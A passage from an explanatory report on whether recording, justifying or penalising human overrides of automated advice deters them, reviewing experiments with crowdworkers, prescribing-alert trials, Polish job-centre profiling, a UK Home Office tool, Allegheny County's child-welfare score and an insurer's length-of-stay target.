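For every 100 images, observed workers switched about 4.3 fewer times and ended with about 2.7 fewer correct answers. Their first choices were no worse, so more than half of the additional overrides must have rejected correct advice. There is weak evidence that they spent about two seconds longer on the first choice, but that choice was not significantly more accurate. They also did not become better at telling good advice from bad. In a simulation, Almog cancelled a random 14% of the private group's switches. The AI's advice then improved accuracy by 20.4 percentage points,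 almost exactly the 20.3 points that the observed workers gained.

Almog knew the correct category for every image, so the experiment can separate overrides of right advice from overrides of wrong advice, which most field studies cannot do. This test judges overrides by their outcome, although a worker who was quite sure of an answer might have had good reason to keep it. But the answers that workers kept became less accurate, as one would expect if they had begun to override on weaker grounds.

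The workers seem to have worried about looking unsure of themselves. After the task, Almog let them choose a quality to emphasise in public feedback on their profiles. In the private group, 11.9% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 25.8% of workers who had learned that the feedback would also show whether they used AI more than average. When returning workers scored one another's profiles, they deducted slightly more for three additional uses of the AI's advice than for one wrong answer, although their own pay depended on picking an accurate partner.

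Half of the observed workers also learned that the specialist had heard about their strong record on the platform. Almog had expected this reassurance to soften the effect of observation, but these workers behaved like the other observed workers. Some said afterwards that the reassurance had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. In a separate online experiment, Almog (2025) found that concern about what others think reduced use of AI advice even when no money depended on it.

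This is good evidence for one part of the deterrence argument, that people change how they treat automated advice when someone important to them can see it. It also counts against assuming that overriding is generally the behaviour people want to hide. The number that Almog showed the specialist could have been read as a rough measure of how readily a worker disagreed with the AI, but workers treated it as a measure of dependence. Professionals may react similarly in some settings. Almog cites research in which physicians rated colleagues who relied on generative AI as having weaker clinical skills. Being observed could make clinicians override less in a hospital where dismissing an alert looks reckless, and more in one where following it looks timid.

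In a recent experiment on oversight, Faas and colleagues varied the choices people had in a simulated drone task, rather than who was watching. Only participants whom the AI left with a single action to select made better decisions than the rest. Those with two options were no more accurate than those with six, even though the AI had removed only unsafe ones. Participants could also refuse every action, the closest equivalent to overriding the AI in this task, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. This is weak evidence about justified overrides, because the AI left the correct action available whenever there was one.

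### From short tasks to careers

The student experiments are better evidence that accountability can increase checking than of how much it would do so at work. Skitka's main flight session had a little over an hour of flying, and the aid failed on 12 of its 100 events. An operator whose system fails once in several thousand uses catches far fewer failures per check, and has to keep checking for years. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. The earlier experiments also had a researcher present as an authority figure, whereas a nurse may stop thinking about a hospital database within a week.

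The consequences for students and doctors differ in kind as well as size. A student who does badly faces at most an awkward conversation with someone who knows the right answer, while a doctor may face an investigator who knows only that the patient came to harm. The laboratory result carries over if that prospect makes the doctor check more. But if it makes her choose whatever is easiest to defend, more accountability could have the opposite effect from the one Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found, and their design could not have revealed this.

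Accountability can also make people learn less from experience, an effect that is hard to detect in a short task. In flight-simulator experiments with novice pilots, and in pilots' own reports of dangerous incidents, those who answered to supervisors in an organisation were less inclined to think about what they could have done differently after a close call. People who reflect less in this way will find it harder to learn which of their overrides were mistakes.

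Almog's workers come closest to having a career at stake, since they earn money and build reputations on the platform. The stake was still small, and a single stranger judged them. Almog argues that the effect would probably be larger in ordinary jobs, where employers use vaguer criteria and judge people on more than accuracy. It seems reasonable that people would respond more strongly to being seen in those jobs, but the direction of their response would depend on what their particular employer admires.

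To test directly whether recording overrides deters people from making them, researchers would tell one group that the system records only their overrides and another that it records their acceptances too, then give both groups advice that is sometimes wrong. None of the experiments described here did this. Prescribing software creates a rougher version of the comparison when it requires doctors to give a reason for rejecting an alert but not for accepting one.

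## Prescribers who must give a reason or get permission

Doctors override most of the drug alerts they see. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2% in the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. Reviewers who checked overrides against patients' charts judged 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate, depending on the hospital and the type of alert. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. The 0% figure comes from an intensive care study of overrides that prescribers had explained as "inaccurate warning".

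The effect of a rule meant to reduce overrides depends on what share of them are sound. If nine in ten overrides at a hospital are sound, a rule that removes overrides at random removes nine sound ones for every careless one. If only three in ten are sound, the same rule removes mostly careless ones.

In another intensive care study in the review, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Hospitals therefore have good reason to make some alerts harder to dismiss, and researchers have tested several ways of doing so in randomised trials. Most of the trials counted prescriptions, and few checked whether patients went without a drug they needed.

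### A written reason for every antibiotic

The best evidence that a required reason changes prescribing comes from BEARI, a trial on antibiotics for colds, flu and acute bronchitis. Viruses cause the vast majority of these infections, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013) set out the design in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*. They suspected that many doctors already knew the guidelines and prescribed antibiotics anyway, so more teaching would achieve little.

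The 18-month trial covered 248 clinicians in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers randomised whole practices so that colleagues worked under the same rules. All the clinicians first took a short online course on the guidelines.

In some practices, an alert appeared whenever a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections. It summarised the guideline and prompted anyone who still wanted to prescribe to write a reason in their own words. The reason went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If the clinician wrote nothing, the system added the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given." to the record. Clinicians who cancelled the order did not have to give a reason, and the sentence was not added. The researchers chose this unequal recording to discourage needless prescriptions.

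Other practices received a form of override audit, in which clinicians got an email every month or two with their own rate of needless antibiotic prescribing and the rate needed to be in the best 10% of their peers. Those in the best 10% read that they were top performers, and the rest read, "You are not a top performer. You are prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics." A third measure showed clinicians a list of other treatments when they entered the diagnosis. Some practices had two or all three measures, and the analysis adjusted for this.

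The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics at visits where the guidelines advised against them. The intervals in the last column give the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| | At the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control practices (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control practices | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Required reason | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points (2.9 to 9.1) |
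| Emails comparing clinicians | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points (1.6 to 6.9) |
| List of other treatments | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (−0.1 to 7.8) |

Antibiotic prescribing also fell steeply in the control practices, so most of the fall from 23.2% to 5.2% would probably have happened even if prescribers hadn't had to give a reason. The rule still prevented about seven prescriptions per 100 visits. This is strong evidence for the fourth premise of the deterrence argument, that people override less when overriding exposes them more.

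It is less clear how much of the effect came from the exposure. Persell and colleagues expected the rule to work in several ways at once. Being asked for a reason reminds a doctor that the prescription departs from professional standards. Colleagues may read the reason and think less of the doctor. Cancelling the order takes less effort than explaining it, and people tend to regret harm from acting more than harm from failing to act. In the threshold model, only the colleagues' lower opinion clearly counts as blame for overriding, while typing the reason belongs in the effort term.

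The emails reduced prescribing nearly as much as the required reason did, without any typing or a note on any patient's record, so concern for reputation can evidently change prescribing by itself. But the list of other treatments put nobody's reputation at stake, and the estimated fall was almost as large, although the trial could not confirm it. Part of the required reason's effect may therefore have come from interrupting the doctor at the right moment.

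The trial is much less informative about justified overrides, because its design excluded most of them. The alert stayed off for patients with certain chronic conditions that make the guidelines less applicable. A doctor who suspected pneumonia could enter that diagnosis and prescribe without giving a reason. In the remaining visits, nearly every antibiotic was unnecessary under the guidelines, so nearly every prescription the rule deterred was one that doctors should not have written. That was good for patients, but the trial doesn't show what the same rule would do if the alert were often wrong.

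### The pilot, in which everyone prescribed less

The same research group had already tried the three measures on 28 clinicians at a large clinic in Chicago. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016) report in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* that needless antibiotic prescribing fell from 24.7% of visits in the year before the pilot to 5.2% during it. But it fell about as far among clinicians who didn't have to give reasons (from 29.4% to 5.9%) as among those who did (from 22.2% to 4.7%). The odds ratio for the required reason was 0.98, where 1 means no effect, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29. The rate fell even among the four clinicians who received none of the measures, from 12.3% to 3.4%.

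Among ten doctors at the clinic who had stayed out of the pilot, the rate fell only from 35.3% to 28.6%. Persell and colleagues think the participants may have changed because they knew researchers were watching a small group. If so, the pilot is evidence that observation alone can deter prescribing, and that a further record adds little for people who already feel watched. But the participants had also volunteered, taken the course and received up to $300 a month, which might also explain the change. With only three or four clinicians in each combination of measures, the pilot could easily have missed an effect as large as the one BEARI found later.

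Unlike most trials in this field, the pilot looked for patients who had gone without an antibiotic they needed. A physician who didn't know which measures applied read the records of patients who were prescribed no antibiotic at a first visit and returned within 30 days with a bacterial respiratory infection. There were 18 such returns. Seven of the patients had received an antibiotic within a day of the first visit, without having to get back in touch. An earlier prescription would probably not have helped in three other cases, but it might have in the remaining eight. None of those eight patients died or had a prolonged hospital stay, and they were spread evenly across the groups.

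This is mildly reassuring about required reasons, but eight cases are too few to reveal a difference between groups. The check also starts from patients who got worse. To count justified prescriptions that doctors didn't write, the reviewer would have had to ask what the first doctor could have known.

Sinusitis and sore throats are a better test, because antibiotics are sometimes right for them and the pilot's alert covered them too. For these conditions, the odds ratio for requiring a reason was 0.77 (interval 0.42 to 1.41), so there was no clear effect in either direction. Clinicians also didn't appear to avoid the alert by changing their diagnoses, since infections that don't call for antibiotics made up 26.0% of respiratory visits before the pilot and 28.7% during it.

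### Opioids, with a gentler rule

A later trial applied the same idea to opioid painkillers but left out the embarrassing sentence. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) studied 22,616 patients with new back pain, joint pain, headaches or similar complaints who had not received an opioid in the previous year. The patients saw 525 clinicians at 48 practices in three American health systems.

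Every practice, including the control group, showed clinicians a guideline when they ordered an opioid. Half the practices also asked the clinician to write a reason, which colleagues could see in the record. The committees in charge of the software had asked the researchers not to flag missing reasons in the record, so a clinician could leave the reason blank without attracting attention. Half the practices, including some of those that asked for a reason, sent monthly emails comparing clinicians with one another.

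Clinicians prescribed an opioid to 4.2% of patients in the control group, 3.6% where they had to give a reason, 2.6% with emails, and 1.9% with both. After adjustment for differences between practices and health systems, the odds ratio was 0.74 (interval 0.46 to 1.18) for the required reason and 0.60 (interval 0.38 to 0.96) for the emails.

The trial doesn't establish that requiring a reason deters prescribers only when leaving it blank is recorded. The interval for required reasons includes both no effect and an effect larger than the one estimated for the emails. Opioid prescribing was also already rare after years of campaigns by states, insurers and the health systems themselves, so there was little left for any new measure to prevent.

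The result for the emails is also weaker than it looks. The first emails went out in May 2019, about eight months after the trial began, but the odds ratio in those practices was already 0.60 before then, although with a wider interval. Kraemer and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have changed their habits because they knew the emails were coming. Or these practices may have prescribed less all along, which the researchers could not check because they could not get accurate data from before the trial. Such feedback has had mixed results elsewhere. Comparing physicians with their peers improved prescribing in four of seven randomised trials in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review.

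Clinicians went ahead with the prescription in 394 of the 447 cases (88.1%) in which the opioid alert appeared. Kraemer and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had decided before they typed the order. If so, requiring a reason may mostly affect clinicians who know that the alert is coming and never place the order. No alert fires in those cases, so a hospital that looked only at the share of alerts overridden would miss them and could wrongly conclude that the rule had deterred nobody.

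The trial did not measure whether doctors wrote fewer justified prescriptions. The researchers accept that a short course of opioids is right for some patients, such as those in severe pain whom other drugs have not helped. But all the outcomes they counted were opioid prescriptions, alone or together with sedatives, so a patient left in severe pain because the doctor didn't want to write an explanation would have counted as a success.

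### Reasons that change nothing

In one large hospital trial, asking for a response had no detectable effect. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two versions of an alert about combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with anti-inflammatory painkillers (NSAIDs). The control version was a warning that needed no response. With the other, prescribers had to pause and enter a specific "reason for override", according to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *Warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs NSAID customized alert*.

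Clinicians who had to respond gave up the order after 114 of 464 alerts (25%), compared with 154 of 560 (28%) for those who saw the passive warning. If anything, overriding was slightly more common when a reason was required. The adjusted odds ratio for going ahead was 1.22 (interval 0.69 to 2.16), which is compatible with a fall in overrides of up to roughly eight percentage points, but not with a fall of close to half.

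Several differences could explain why requiring a reason worked for antibiotics but not in the warfarin trial. BEARI's clinicians knew that colleagues would see their reasons, and a blank would also have been visible. They had also agreed to take part in a study of their prescribing and had just revised the guidelines. The warfarin trial covered all the resident physicians and nurse practitioners who treated inpatients at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals, and many of them probably saw the alert as one more box to clear. Even if the alert had worked, the trial would not have revealed whether it also discouraged justified overrides, because Strom and colleagues counted every repeated order as inappropriate, including orders for patients who needed both drugs.

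At two hospitals in Riyadh, physicians had to choose a reason from a menu each time they overrode a medication alert, but most of their choices explained little or nothing. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4,446,730 alerts from two and a half years, of which physicians overrode 95.2%. For 37.7% of the overrides, physicians chose the menu option "No Overridden Reason Selected", and for another 43.4% they chose "Physician Approved Override". They typed something in only 13,461 cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

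The number of alerts helps to explain this. Drug orders for hospital inpatients generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered, and most alerts in the two hospitals warned of duplicate drugs. A doctor who combined warfarin tablets of different strengths to make a nine-milligram dose could set off several of these warnings at once. At another large health system, *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a count of 53,106 interruptive alerts a month for inpatients, which took clinicians about 71 hours. That is an average of less than five seconds per alert, which is enough time to pick the first item on a menu but not to write an explanation.

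An empty or meaningless reason is not a sign of a bad decision. Two pharmacists in Riyadh checked 307 of the overrides against patients' records and judged 244 (79.5%) appropriate. They sampled similar numbers from most types of alert, so duplicate-drug alerts, which made up four-fifths of the total, were only 37 of the 307. They approved 86.5% of those 37, but only 43.2% of the overrides of alerts about newly recorded allergies. Most of the physicians who typed nonsense were therefore probably right to override, but they recorded nothing to show it, even though the entry might later become evidence in a lawsuit.

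Reasons that look sensible can also be uninformative. Poly and colleagues point out that when doctors entered "will monitor", nothing confirmed that they then monitored the patient. They also describe a prescriber who overrode an alert about a patient's recorded reaction to the antibiotic vancomycin, stating that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. An auditor who read only that reason would have approved the override, but the patient developed a patchy rash.

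### When the software blocks the order

During the same period, Penn's researchers also tested a much stronger alert for orders that combined warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that greatly increases the risk of bleeding in patients on warfarin. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the alert a "nearly hard stop". The alert blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. For clinicians in the control group, the hospitals kept their usual practice of having a pharmacist intervene to determine whether the prescription should change.

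The trial involved 1,981 clinicians and 342 alerts. Clinicians who met the block did not re-enter the order within ten minutes in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) in the control group. In the other trials, required reasons and emails had much smaller effects on what prescribers did after an alert. The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the difference somewhat, since a pharmacist could have persuaded a doctor in the control group to change the prescription later in the day.

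After six months the university's ethics board ended the trial because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, though none came to harm. The board had at first refused to allow the trial because it thought the block was so certain to work that leaving the control group without it would be unethical.

These delays are the clearest evidence in any of the prescribing trials that a measure against overriding can obstruct justified overrides. The four patients needed the drugs, so clinicians were right to order them despite the alert, but the block delayed the orders. The trial's main outcome would not have shown this, because any order that the clinician didn't re-enter within ten minutes counted as a "desired response". A patient left waiting for a necessary drug could therefore be included in the 57.2%.

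If clinicians facing the block had re-entered orders as often as the control group did, they would have done so about 168 times out of 194. They did so 83 times, so by this rough estimate the block removed or delayed about 85 overrides. If the four delays were among them, at least one lost override in about twenty was justified. The true share may be higher, because a delay is counted only if somebody notices it. Brian Strom, who led the research, says the combination is sometimes warranted, for instance in patients with HIV, and some 300 patients a year at the two hospitals continued to receive both drugs. In the other 80 or so lost overrides, the block may have spared some patients a dangerous bleed.

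The trial is much weaker evidence that *recording* deters overrides. Doctors in both groups could expect to have to justify ordering the combination, either to a pharmacist or by certifying that it was needed. The block mainly added an obstacle, since the order could not go through until the doctor cleared it. The harm was delayed treatment, as one would expect if doctors wanted to prescribe but couldn't do so quickly. A doctor who feared the record might instead have abandoned the order. And when the same researchers asked prescribers only for a reason, with no block, prescribers did not override less often.

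Having to certify that a patient needed a risky drug combination may still have deterred some doctors, because it put their names to a claim that could prove wrong. To separate this effect from that of the delay, researchers would need a group that had to sign the same certificate but whose orders went through immediately.

### Reviews of hard stops

Later research confirms that hard stops are effective but provides little evidence about their harms. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a review of 32 articles by researchers at Yale. They defined a hard stop more strictly, as a block that users can't pass at all or can pass only with a third party's approval. With a soft stop, the user can continue after entering a reason. Four studies compared the two directly. The hard stop was more effective in three, and the fourth, on renewing orders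 to restrain patients, found no difference. None of the four compared rates of adverse events, so the review can't show whether requiring approval instead of a reason prevents a greater number of justified overrides.

The review also found that some clinicians avoided hard stops in ways that made patient records worse. At one hospital, they abandoned a template for chemotherapy notes because it contained a hard stop. In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the alert threshold. Doctors often completed a compulsory pain assessment in the quickest way available, even when this produced contradictory notes. Hard stops can therefore reduce the number of recorded overrides while also making patient information less reliable.

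Poly and colleagues recommend hard stops for alerts about drug interactions, kidney function and older patients, reasoning that prescribers override these inappropriately more often. A hard stop is reasonable for a drug combination that is almost never right. A general policy of hard stops is hard to reconcile with their own figures, because the share of drug-interaction overrides that were appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Where 95% of overrides are appropriate, a hard stop would mostly obstruct doctors who were right. A hospital would need to know its own figure for a specific alert before adding a hard stop to it.

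*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a more recent systematic review, cites the four patients whose treatment was delayed at Penn when it urges designers to look for unintended consequences. It also notes that randomised trials support only alerts that interrupt the prescriber. Passive alerts had good results as well, but only in studies that weren't randomised. Interruptive alerts therefore have the best evidence, although doctors find them the most tiresome and dismiss them most often.

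### Machine learning and required reasons

The alerts in these trials followed fixed rules, such as a warning whenever two named drugs appear together. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial now under way that ties requests for reasons to a machine-learning prediction. It is the closest of the prescribing trials to human oversight of AI. Each week, software at UPMC, a health system based in Pennsylvania, calculates patients' risk of overdosing on opioids within the next three months and flags those whose risk exceeds a fixed threshold.

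The researchers assigned 181 primary care practices to three groups. Clinicians in the first group see nothing new. Those in the second see an unobtrusive flag at the side of a high-risk patient's chart. Those in the third see the flag and receive prompts. One prompt gives the option to order naloxone, which can reverse an overdose. Others are requests for a short reason when the clinician newly prescribes an opioid, orders a daily dose equivalent to more than 50 milligrams of morphine, or combines an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative.

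Clinicians can dismiss these requests without giving a reason, but a dismissed request returns at the next visit where it applies, while a written reason stops it for three months. This gives a doctor who has considered a patient's dose and wants to keep it an incentive to explain why, which BEARI's alert did not. The arrangement might therefore produce more informative reasons than a menu that appears with every order, although a doctor could presumably stop the requests for just as long by typing something meaningless like "CCCC".

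The main outcome is a score from zero to three. A patient gets one point for having naloxone, one for an opioid dose below the 50-milligram level and one for not taking opioids and benzodiazepines together. The main comparison is between the third group and usual care, so it will combine the effects of the flag, the naloxone prompt and the requests for reasons. When planning the trial, Gellad and colleagues assumed that the full package would raise the share of patients with naloxone from 12% to 20.7%, but the share without a high dose only from 90% to 92.7%. They therefore expect most of the improvement to be in naloxone, and they assumed that the flag alone would raise that share to 17.3%, with the prompts adding the rest. The separate results for dose and drug combinations will be more useful for judging the effect of giving reasons, especially the difference between the second and third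 groups.

Those results won't show which overrides were justified either. The software will flag some patients wrongly, and a document attached to the alerts gives clinicians its error rates. A doctor may have good reason to continue a dose above the threshold if the patient has been stable on it for years. If the doctor lowers that dose to avoid the prompt, the patient's score rises by one point, as it would if the doctor had corrected a dangerous prescription. The researchers will also count emergency visits and hospital stays, which could reveal some of the harm from cutting doses too far, but not untreated pain at home. They enrolled 798 patients for the main analysis between March and May 2025 and expect results by mid-2027.

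## Caseworkers and employees whose overrides are explained, counted or punished

Caseworkers and company employees usually have less independence than doctors, who keep a good deal of it even when they have to explain an override. A manager can set the pace of their work, count how often each of them disagrees with the software, and dismiss those who do so too often.

### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

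Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a 24-question scoring program to sort unemployed people into three groups, and nobody could appeal against the result. The program took eight answers from data the office already held, such as age and education, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview by ticking answers from fixed lists. People in the second group could apply for the widest range of help. About a third of the unemployed fell into the third group, and job centres had nothing to offer most of them.

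Counsellors could accept the result without explanation, but to change it they had to type a justification, and the program recorded the change. A message highlighted in green reminded them that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed only 0.58% of results, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one.

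These two figures are consistent. The average counsellor had 234 clients in 2014, so at a rate of 0.58% a counsellor would change one or two results across the entire list. About half the counsellors had evidently learned how to override the program but hardly ever did so.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska partly blame the required justification, which took time to write and could be inspected by the ministry. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. If a justification took two minutes to type, it would have lengthened a four-minute interview by half. In the threshold model, that is a large increase in effort, even for a counsellor who isn't worried about how anyone will react.

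The researchers returned to the question with interviews, official documents and statistics. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that counsellors were reluctant to override the program even though they were critical of it. They trace this reluctance to policy and how offices were run, and they also discuss electronic surveillance and working conditions. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) draws on a mixed-methods study of the same program and adds the counsellors' professionalism and the technology itself as influences.

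This research makes it hard to believe that counsellors simply agreed with the program. It tells us much less about how much lack of time and fear of inspection each mattered, because the same rule produced both. Every justification took a counsellor some minutes to write, and the ministry could then read it. The ministry could have separated the two effects by dropping the demand for a justification in some offices while still recording the changes there.

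Counsellors could also influence the result without openly correcting it, because they chose most of the inputs. The program asked why a person found it difficult to take up work and offered 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless clients if the main problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless client ended up in the third group, whatever the score. The 0.58% therefore understates how often counsellors substituted their own judgement. Counsellors who worked around the program cared about the result, since anyone who only wanted to save time would have accepted whatever it produced. They were avoiding the typing, the record or both.

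A counsellor who wrongly accepted a result faced almost no risk. Clients couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and some didn't know which group they were in, or even that there were groups. As with the loan officer's wrong refusals, nobody would see the mistake, so even a mild fear of the ministry would be enough to stop a counsellor who was only slightly concerned about a client from overriding the result.

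Nobody knows how many of the missing overrides would have been justified, and some would probably have hurt the client. The ministry's training materials told counsellors they could change a result when a person's attitude didn't seem to match their answers, which encouraged counsellors to override on suspicion. A homeless client loses access to help if a counsellor moves them into the third group, so recording overrides may have protected some clients from harmful ones.

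### Rejecting a recommendation at the UK Home Office

The Home Office, Britain's immigration ministry, has a tool with a similar imbalance. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) applies rules to case records and recommends which action an official should consider next for a particular person. The official then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year obtaining documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. The training materials refer to deportations, which the Home Office calls returns, and to conditions of immigration bail. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The antibiotic alerts were also unequal, asking doctors for a reason only if they went ahead with the prescription, but those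 researchers knew that nearly all the prescriptions were unnecessary. There is no comparable evidence that nearly all rejections of IPIC's recommendations are mistakes.

Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International sees this as further pressure to accept. It could be, since managers have more time to get a rejection reversed. But an unsure official might also find it easier to reject, knowing the decision can still be changed. The shorter time limit for changing an acceptance is more worrying, because an official who accepts too quickly has less time to correct the mistake.

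The Home Office gave its own account of the tool in an earlier dispute over what information it had to publish. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in the UK, ruled on the dispute in November 2024. Its *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) quotes the Home Office as saying that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects" and that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations. Accepting a recommendation doesn't start the action by itself, because an official still has to enter it in the main casework system.

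If this is accurate, managers aren't deterring overrides by telling staff to keep their rejections down, but the effort of writing explanations could still deter them. Privacy International says that officials work under "punishing targets" and backlogs. A target for the number of cases cleared can discourage rejections even if it doesn't refer to them, because every explanation takes time away from the next case. The extra step after accepting somewhat reduces the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting, and may also give the official a second chance to notice a mistake.

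On 18 August 2025, Privacy International asked the ICO to act against IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review the electronic tagging of migrants. *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that unclear guidance and "design nudges" lead officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It says some reviews may be so thin that the decision is in effect fully automated, which data protection law restricts. Privacy International has reported no ruling on the complaint. The ICO's 2024 decision was about whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret. In it, the ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC but didn't examine how carefully officials check its recommendations.

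Neither the decision notice nor Privacy International's two accounts gives the share of recommendations that officials reject, so the claim of deterrence is a reasonable inference from the design of the screen, unsupported by measurement. The Home Office says it checks a random sample of data from its rules every year. It could learn much more by having experienced caseworkers review a sample of accepted recommendations, without telling them the first official's decision, and counting how many they would have rejected.

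### Child-welfare workers who overrode the score

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect and decide whether each report should lead to an investigation. Since August 2016 a tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. The screen labels a case a "mandatory screen-in" if the score for the predicted risk that the authorities will later remove a child from the home reaches 18. A worker can still close the case without an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

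Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong data, in some cases zeros where the records held real entries. As a result, workers saw scores that were too high or too low, though most of the errors were small. Showing workers false scores as an experiment would have been unethical, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the accident to find out whether workers followed wrong scores as readily as right ones. They recalculated each score from the correct data and compared it with the score the worker had seen.

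| What the worker saw | To go against it | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | Needed a supervisor's approval | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label shown by mistake | Needed a supervisor's approval | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | Needed no approval | About 30% |
| Score of 11 to 15, too low | Needed no approval | Almost 60% |

Workers and their supervisors overrode the label in about a third of all cases that carried it, and in 43% of the cases that carried it by mistake. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. When workers investigated families with a score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher, the county later offered services in more than half of the cases, compared with 15% for other families with scores in that range.

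The workers had taken the tool into account. Of the cases that qualified for the label on the correct data, 58% were investigated before the launch and 71% afterwards, while the share of all reports investigated stayed at around 45%.

This is better evidence about justified overrides than the Polish or British material. Workers had heard the caller and could look up the correct records in the county's database, so a worker who distrusted a faulty score could have had good reasons at the time. But the recalculated score is only what the tool would have predicted without the fault, and that prediction could still be wrong about a family. The later decision to offer services is a more independent check, though it exists only for families that the county investigated. It can therefore confirm that a worker was right to investigate a case with a low score, but not that a worker was right to close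 a case with a high one.

Closing a labelled case was the override that needed approval, and the evidence on it is weaker than the 43% suggests. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later and fuller analysis by the same researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) under the same main title, examined 12,680 reports from before the launch and 10,946 from after it, adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker. Only 41 cases carried the label by mistake. The odds of an investigation in these cases were about 2.4 times as high as in comparable cases without the label (p = 0.02, above the researchers' stricter threshold of 0.01). Once investigated, families in the mislabelled cases also appeared less likely to need services. The researchers conclude that the need for approval may have led workers to carry out some unnecessary investigations.

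So workers corrected the tool freely where they could act alone, and perhaps less freely where they needed permission. This fits the deterrence argument, but the risk of blame, like the paperwork, gave workers a reason not to close a case. If a child comes to harm after a worker closes a case, there may be an inquiry, whereas a needless investigation distresses a family but seldom gets anyone into trouble. Workers might have been reluctant to close labelled cases even if they could have done so with one click, and the word "mandatory" probably added to any reluctance. With 41 cases, no analysis could separate these influences.

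Overriding was easier at the hotline than in a Polish job centre for several reasons. Workers could see the original records, and many had done the job before the tool existed. The county also couldn't investigate every report, so supervisors had a practical reason to approve closing doubtful ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who start after such a tool is introduced, and never learn to read the records without it, will catch as many errors.

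Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched workers at the Allegheny hotline and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. They found that organisational pressures and incentives influenced how far workers relied on the tool there too, as did information workers had about a family that the tool lacked. In their account of the procedure, which differs slightly from the earlier one, the screener makes a recommendation, the supervisor takes the final decision, and a supervisor who wants to close a case with a score of 18 or more has to go through a special override process.

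The county has since added an opposite default, under which the software proposes closing a case if the score is 12 or lower and every child in the case is at least seven years old. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department writes that supervisors may override both defaults "and do so regularly". This is the county's own account and doesn't show that the overrides are good ones, but it suggests that supervisors there aren't afraid to disagree with the software.

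Human oversight has also had good results in child protection outside Allegheny. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which teams could consult a similar score for a random selection of reported families. It found that human oversight of the algorithm can make decisions more efficient and fairer. But the experiment varied access to the score, not what happened to workers who disagreed with it.

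### An insurer's target for length of stay

The clearest allegations that an employer punished overrides concern naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit after leaving hospital. In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, reported on internal documents that set employees a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the number of days the software predicted, down from 3% previously. Former employees told the reporters that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, entitled the patient to more days.

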